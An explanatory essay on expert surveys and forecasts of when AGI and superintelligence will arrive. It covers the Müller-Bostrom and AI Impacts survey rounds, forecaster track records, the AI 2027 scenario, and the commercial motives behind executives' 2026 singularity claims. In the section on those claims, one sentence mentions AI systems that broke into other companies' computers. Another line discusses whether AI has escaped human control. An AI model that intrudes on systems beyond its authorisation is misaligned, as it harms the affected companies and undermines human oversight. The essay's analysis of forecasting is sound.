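Finally, companies should report their failures. As with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, readers can learn little about reliability from a success unless they know how many attempts there were. In 2025, one of three AI-written papers from Sakana, a Japanese AI company, passed peer review at a conference workshop, and readers can judge that result because they know about the other two.

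## Surveys and interviews of researchers

Since 2012, several groups have surveyed hundreds of researchers, most of whom don't work for a frontier lab, so the results don't rely on any one company's word. The answers depend heavily on who replied, when they replied and how the question was worded, though newspapers often report them simply as what experts believe.

### The main surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) set the pattern for later surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. They were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well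 as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

They also asked how soon afterwards machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. The groups disagreed much more about this step than about the first. The median estimate for 30 years was 90% among the AGI conference participants and 50% among the most cited authors.

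In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it in 1998, would arrive. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. These answers are compatible with Müller and Bostrom's result, because someone who expected high-level machine intelligence in 2040 and superintelligence a decade or two later would also have picked "more than 25 years". Someone who expected superintelligence in the year 2500 would have picked the same answer.

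AI Impacts runs the largest series of these surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that for the first round, in 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of the 19,874 people invited to that round replied, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of those who replied.

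| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts also uses the name "high-level machine intelligence", but its definition is much harder to meet. A machine has to beat human workers at every task, while Müller and Bostrom only require it to match a typical person in most professions. So although 2042 is close to Müller and Bostrom's 2040, the later respondents expected much faster progress.

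Even the newest answers are almost two years old, so they predate GPT-5, the Riemann proof and all other developments in 2025 and 2026. They also probably under-represent frontier labs, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest round didn't reply, and they may think differently from those who did. About 40% of respondents in 2023 gave human extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that the true figure would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. The same bias could affect the dates researchers forecast. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but they couldn't compare the opinions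 of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by questioning the same kinds of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People who quote these dates often leave out the condition, but it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%. However, the institute only counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is not far short of superintelligence.

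### Tasks and occupations

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047 as the year machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 as the year they would be able to take over every occupation. This 69-year gap is very odd, because a machine that does every task better than a surgeon can presumably replace the surgeon, so the second date should be no later than the first. The survey's other rounds also had large gaps.

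AI Impacts often gives different versions of a question to random groups of respondents, so the people who answered about occupations were probably no more sceptical than the others. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

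A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 2040 (17 years away) with the first wording and 2057 (34 years away) with the second.

By comparison, the date for tasks moved only 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the period in which ChatGPT came out. So it makes little sense to quote 2047 or 2116 as the date experts expect. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to the two questions and giving a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Changes over time are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording stays nearly the same from round to round. Both dates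 have become much earlier since 2022.

Neither question is about superintelligence. Both include physical work such as wiring a house, which makes the forecast dates later, but require machines only to be better than people, not far better, which makes the dates earlier. AI Impacts separately asked how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans at all professions once it can do every task. The median answer in 2023 was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within 30 years. The median respondent also thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

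### Whether current methods are enough

Researchers are more sceptical that known methods will lead to superintelligence. In a survey for a 2025 AAAI panel on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI.

A newer poll found less scepticism. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough. This was a small poll by a news site, and its question differed from AAAI's, so the fall from 76% to 52.4% may not reflect a change in opinion.

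In the same poll, some researchers who thought AGI needs a breakthrough did not think it was far away. Of the 103 researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 18% must be in both groups. Presumably most of them expect the breakthrough by 2031.

### Twenty-five interviews

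Surveys report researchers' estimates but seldom their reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers to interviews about AI systems that do AI research, and 25 agreed. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews were anonymous, lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and took place in August and September 2025.

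Nearly everyone accepted that AI could improve itself recursively, though Field and colleagues mention one dissenter in one passage and two in another. Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which models become good at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole projects. But 16 raised technical constraints as reasons to doubt explosive growth. Compute was the most common, in 11 interviews, and five participants mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder. One PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few ideas that matter. The agents that later failed to produce acceptable NeurIPS papers had the same difficulty.

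The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. But one professor expected AI to do a PhD student's work and saw no obstacle, and the former lab researchers had mixed views.

The sample is small and not random. People who publish on recursive self-improvement are more likely than others to think it possible, so the near-unanimity is weak evidence about the field as a whole. One author coded the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants into the categories for several of the charts. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many are on each side.

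### Why lab researchers and academics differ

Participants offered three explanations for the split. Lab researchers may know more, believers may be more likely to join labs, or people may believe what serves their interests.

One former lab researcher favoured the first explanation, saying that people inside the labs had watched models improve for years and remembered earlier arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". But outsiders could watch the same arguments fail a few months later, when the models came out, so much of this experience isn't secret. If private knowledge were the whole explanation, former staff should also agree with current staff, at least until their knowledge went out of date. The former staff had mixed views, which counts slightly against this, although there were only four of them.

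There is better evidence for self-selection. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, too, the AGI conference participants were the most confident that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within 30 years. That was in 2012, when nobody had an unreleased model like today's to learn from and much less money was at stake. Self-selection can therefore produce a large gap without inside knowledge or commercial interest. This doesn't show that it produced the gap between the labs and academia, but several of the lab participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. Their departure would also make academia more sceptical, even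 if nobody changed their mind.

Self-interest is the hardest explanation to test. A startup founder among the participants said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and the more sceptical participants thought this encouraged exaggeration. Anonymous participants gain nothing by boasting to investors, but owning shares in a lab may have led someone to believe its claims sincerely. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Academics have interests too. One participant said that a researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned the fear of losing funding.

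All three explanations are probably partly true. To separate them, someone would have to question the same researchers before they join a lab, while they work there and after they leave. If their forecasts hardly changed, self-selection would be the main cause. If their forecasts changed when they joined, the cause could be either knowledge or financial interest. Giving a few outsiders the same access but no shares would help to tell which.

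### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said between 2018 and March 2026 about AI's risks into conclusions and premises. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for points where the two were incompatible. Of 9,182 pairs, 82% contradicted each other. The table shows what kinds of premise the basic disagreements were about, and how often each kind would have come up if people disagreed about it in proportion to how much they talked about it.

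| Kind of premise | Share of basic disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether good AI systems could make it possible to recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun's argument assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so on this reading he accepts that it is possible, although he is usually counted as a sceptic.

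The study is about danger, but it also bears on feasibility because ten of the optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the same guest's argument appears in many pairs. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but they didn't check how disagreements were later classified. If the result holds, better information about today's models won't quickly bring the two sides together, since they already agree on most of it. Experiments on the causal questions, such as whether AI research can speed up without more chips, might do so.

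### The charge of circularity

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that surveys can repeat the arguments they appear to support. In his 2014 book, Bostrom rejects the arguments that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave for a coming singularity, and uses expert surveys for his dates instead. But Fisher and Severini think many of the experts had themselves absorbed Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas, so the survey hides the old argument and gives it "an air of scientific credibility". They point out that about 68% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences the two had organised or hosted, and that people who don't take AGI seriously are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

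Part of this charge can be checked, because Müller and Bostrom published the results for each group. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors had no particular connection to them, and both groups gave a median date of 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, only ten years later than the whole sample. But their median estimates of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that were 55% and 50% respectively, compared with 75% overall. So the recruitment made little difference to the date but a large difference to the estimate for superintelligence, which matters more here.

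A defender can add that AI Impacts finds its respondents through lists of published authors, which answers the complaint about conferences. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 also suggests that respondents were reacting to new systems, since Kurzweil's arguments hadn't changed. But if a researcher says 2042 because she has extended an exponential curve, her answer adds little to the curve, and readers would do better to examine the curve. Her endorsement is still some evidence, because she might have noticed a flaw that they would miss.

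Sceptics' forecasts also depend on inherited assumptions. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92%.

### What agreement among experts can show

How much agreement is worth depends on how independently people reached it. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $n$ opinions is only as good as averaging

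$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,580 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but AI researchers read the same papers and see the same charts, so it is unlikely to be close to zero. A larger survey gives a more precise estimate of what researchers think, but it hardly reduces the errors they share.

Agreement is broadest on the claim that superintelligence, or at least human-level AI, is possible. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the 2026 Cybernews poll, only 3.9% said that AGI was impossible. The questions and respondents were different, but the change is too large to dismiss. Still, anyone can check the arguments from physics and the brain directly, so survey evidence is least needed for this claim.

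Surveys are more useful for judging whether known methods are enough to build superintelligence. Failed experiments that nobody publishes give researchers a sense of what current methods can't do, which outsiders find hard to acquire. Most researchers think superintelligence needs something new, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who says the rest is only engineering. It isn't proof, because a researcher can know that a method fails today without knowing whether it will still fail with a hundred times the compute.

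Experts disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Musk claims that superintelligence has arrived, but only 5.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll agreed that it already exists.

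## How earlier predictions turned out

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to give some idea of how good the predictions were. The best-known failures came from people who overestimated how fast AI would progress. In the last few years, though, many forecasters have underestimated its progress, at least on questions with a clear answer.

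### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from publications going back to 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the median answer of a survey, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. A few people had predicted only superintelligence, or only something short of human-level AI, and he used their dates unchanged.

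The experts' predictions often differed by 50 years or more. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had made the predictions better. They blame the lack of feedback, because someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out whether they were right. Predicting a date about 20 years away is also convenient, since it makes the predictor's work look important but won't embarrass them during their current career. The data didn't support a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

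Armstrong and Sotala's study is weaker than its reputation. They compared expert and non-expert predictions by looking at graphs, and most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012. So they showed that the two groups gave similar dates, but not that they were equally accurate. People who announce a date may also be unusually optimistic. In a survey the AI researcher Donald Michie ran in the 1970s, most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

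Some early optimists were wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true, and how late the theorem was depends on which theorems count as important. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That prediction failed, as did Good's guess that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

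A list of failed predictions about human-level AI is bound to be one-sided, because until it arrives, only people who expected it too early can be proven wrong. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take 500 years, or that it was impossible, could not have been proven wrong yet. Testing the doubters requires predictions about smaller steps along the way.

### Forecasts that were too low

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced many such predictions. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores. Four of these questions were about AI performance. The table shows the probability each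 group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

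A forecast of 2.3% isn't necessarily a mistake when the event happens, but four misses in a row are harder to excuse. If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The questions aren't independent, though, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed on all of them, so it is fairer to count this as one large error than as four.

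The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these rules, because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that preferring an expert's intuition to a trend line requires a good reason.

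Later forecasts were too low as well. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, but this may overstate how quickly models improved. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though between them they had solved three. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly have solved five.

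In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already about 4 hours.

The Riemann hypothesis is a striking case, though the forecasts for it are harder to score than the headlines suggest. Hindustan Times reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested in October 2026 that humans and AI might solve it by 2050. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast was still 2035 a week before the proof came out.

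Other forecasts covered all of the Clay Institute's prize problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially help solve one. They gave it 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the Riemann proof counts, that happened little more than a year later. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question only counts a solution if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published the result. Alpöge guided Claude, and no journal has published the whole proof, so this forecast hasn't failed yet.

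Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They thought people are quite good at predicting how long a lot of ordinary work will take, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If superintelligence also depends on ideas that nobody has had, it could arrive much earlier than expected as easily as much later.

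Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more accurate forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited on X and through a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%) and too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They were forecasting one year ahead, which is much easier than the three years in the tournament, so their better results don't prove that they were better forecasters.

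### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then reaching superintelligence, all in 2027. It was not quite a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that each added detail made the story less likely to come true exactly as told. But the scenario contains many dated numbers, more than most statements about superintelligence do.

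In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If progress continued at that rate, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

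| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | 0 to 2 months ahead |

The authors published their calculations in a spreadsheet, but they still made many judgment calls about their own work. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to stop these from dominating. This gave a less flattering number than the mean of the individual predictions (75%) or their median (84%). Progress on coding time horizons ran at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, but at 104% of the pace their model implied, because the graph contained an error. An outside examiner would probably have compared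 progress with the graph, since that is what readers saw.

The grading is weakest on how much AI speeds up AI research. Nobody had measured this directly, so the authors compared their old estimate with their new one. Between the two estimates, METR published a trial showing that AI slowed programmers down, and the authors lowered their estimate of the starting level. Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario, highlighted the very low score of 17% for this item. One author replied that the score mostly reflected the lower starting estimate, not slow growth since then.

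The scenario will probably look less accurate at the end of 2026. Its pace implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Mythos Preview's horizon is 4 hours, so reaching 120 takes almost five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, a model with that horizon would arrive about 20 months after spring 2026, around the end of 2027, which is a year later than the scenario implies.

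Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, in 2021, covering the next five years. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander credits him with getting nearly all of it right. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but he lists some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it happened in 2022.

A detailed model can fail because of one bad number. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, which used trends in computing power to predict when advanced AI would arrive. Her figures for spending and chip prices held up well, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, her rate gives a 3.7-fold gain instead of a 243-fold gain.

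### Believers and sceptics by name

Individuals rarely make predictions precise enough to score, but *2025 in AI predictions* rates several. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, which the review rates mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defined as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. This prediction was false, as was Aidan McLau's forecast, made with 60% confidence, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. McLau missed by less than a year if one ignores which company made the model and how much a human helped. The experts who gave a 10% chance by 2027 were more cautious but may have been further from the truth.

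The sceptic Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had chosen with Miles Brundage. Nobody seems to have shown that one did, so he was apparently right, and his judgment about 2025 was much better than Musk's. But the prediction was fairly safe, because the tasks are so hard and he made it during 2025. Its success is weak evidence of whether a system will solve five of them by 2030.

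*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by another sceptic, includes the forecast that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Naming a date is to the writer's credit, but the word "meaningfully" leaves room to score the forecast differently. Someone who accepts Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does could call it false now, while someone who looks at the steady pace of Epoch's index could say it is holding up. Neither Crowcroft's remark that AGI is a long way off nor Altman's remark about the singularity can be scored at all.

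The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are the sceptics with the best-documented record, and they predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. They could still be right about superintelligence. Even if they underestimated how quickly models would improve at mathematics, they could be right that mathematics is a poor guide to everything else.

### Why a good record may not carry over

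Sarma and colleagues explain why people who have forecast AI well so far may not be reliable guides to superintelligence. AGI is a one-time event that hasn't happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Most old predictions were informal and had vague targets. And someone can be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a known test by next year, but badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. Forecasters can answer the first question by extending a trend, then check the score and learn from dozens of similar questions, but they can't do any of this for the second.

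The available data suggest this worry is justified. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about superintelligence, because one thinks benchmarks measure most of what matters and the other doesn't.

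It is also unclear whether to trust AI researchers, who know the technology but usually have no training in forecasting, or superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting but usually don't know the technology. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each group should get. The researchers did better on the tournament's AI questions, but four closely related questions are weak evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's mind, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

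One of the tournament's remaining questions asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only

$$\frac{0.99}{0.91} \approx 1.09$$

to one, which is almost no evidence at all. So unless AGI arrives early, even a question with a firm deadline will barely help to tell which group was better calibrated.

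## Commercial interests behind public statements

Past forecasts are a poor guide to who is right about superintelligence, so many people look instead at what a speaker stands to gain. The heads of AI companies can gain a great deal. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders held about 10% of the company, a stake that The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values at roughly $150 billion. If optimism about AI raises the share price by 1%, the founders together gain about $1.5 billion. Critics conclude that executives predict superintelligence because they profit from doing so. That may be true of some executives, but it is harder to show than it seems, and it wouldn't settle whether superintelligence is feasible.

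### The charge of promotion

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told the news agency AFP that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*). The investments have grown a lot since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments even if customers stop buying. That is about 11 years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors will accept this risk more readily if they expect AI that can do almost any job.

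In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that investors stop asking when a company will make a profit if they believe it is building humanity's last invention. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, says the same belief attracts researchers, who want to work where the future is being made. He also thinks that safety teams give companies moral cover, because ordinary regulation looks trivial next to research on preventing human extinction.

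O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour, employees threatened to leave in large numbers, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was always about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows that the board had less power than OpenAI's investors and staff, but it is poor evidence of what anyone believed, since an employee who sincerely expected Altman to build superintelligence would also have wanted him back.

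He also finds it suspicious that people keep predicting human-level AI in five to 20 years, which is near enough to justify investment now and far enough away that they won't be held to account. Armstrong and Sotala noticed a similar pattern, but in predictions going back to 1950, when hardly anyone could make money from them. Money may encourage people to repeat such predictions, but it can't be the only reason they make them.

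The critics disagree about regulation. O'Sullivan says that talk of future catastrophe distracts governments from present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers, and helps companies escape oversight. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite complaint in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means getting the government to pass rules that suit one company and burden its rivals. Both critics could be partly right, because a large company might want rules that it can afford to follow and a start-up can't. But if opposing regulation and asking for it both count as signs of self-interest, we can't judge a company's sincerity by its position on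 regulation.

### The singularity claims of 2026

The accusation intensified in the summer of 2026. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk then posted that the singularity had arrived, citing AI systems that had broken into other companies' computers and solved open mathematical problems. Altman made a similar claim a few weeks later.

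According to The Week, Gary Marcus wrote that Altman was "simply aping Elon". He considered several meanings of the word and argued that none fits. He said the age of abundance that Musk promises has not come, and technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch these systems off. He thinks greed is the main reason they don't. He also described a "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly hire people again. Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

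Marcus and Crowcroft have good reasons to doubt the claims, but they offer little direct evidence about motives. They mostly infer the motive from the weakness of the claim, and people also make weak claims sincerely. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gave Live Science an explanation that requires no dishonesty. On an exponential curve, he said, the future always looks impossibly steep and the past always looks flat. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, then gains another 1,024 in the eleventh. Each year's gain equals the whole previous total, so someone watching from inside a lab could feel in any year that everything is about to change. This makes it easier to believe that Altman is sincere, but it also makes his impression weaker evidence.

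### Warnings that advertise

AI executives also warn that their products could kill everyone. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, offers an explanation of how such warnings could help sell the products. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies his term "criti-hype" to warnings about AI. A critic who warns that a product will take over the world has accepted the seller's account of how powerful it is, and disagrees only about whether that power is good.

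In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects this to the writer Cory Doctorow's claim that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning technology that supposedly makes people unable to resist buying things. Someone who attacks Meta for controlling minds is then repeating its sales pitch. Kersting thinks AI companies do the same on purpose. He says they claim "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", and everyone else comes to depend on them.

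A company's warning isn't necessarily a statement against its own interest. The warning could still be true, just as a company that sold explosives could accurately advertise how dangerous they were.

### Evidence that executives mean it

Several people who run AI companies took superintelligence seriously before it could make them rich. Shane Legg was working with Marcus Hutter on a definition of machine intelligence in 2007, three years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is good evidence that they didn't invent their views to attract investors. But at the time they mostly believed that superintelligence was possible and dangerous, which doesn't support Altman's much stronger statement in 2026.

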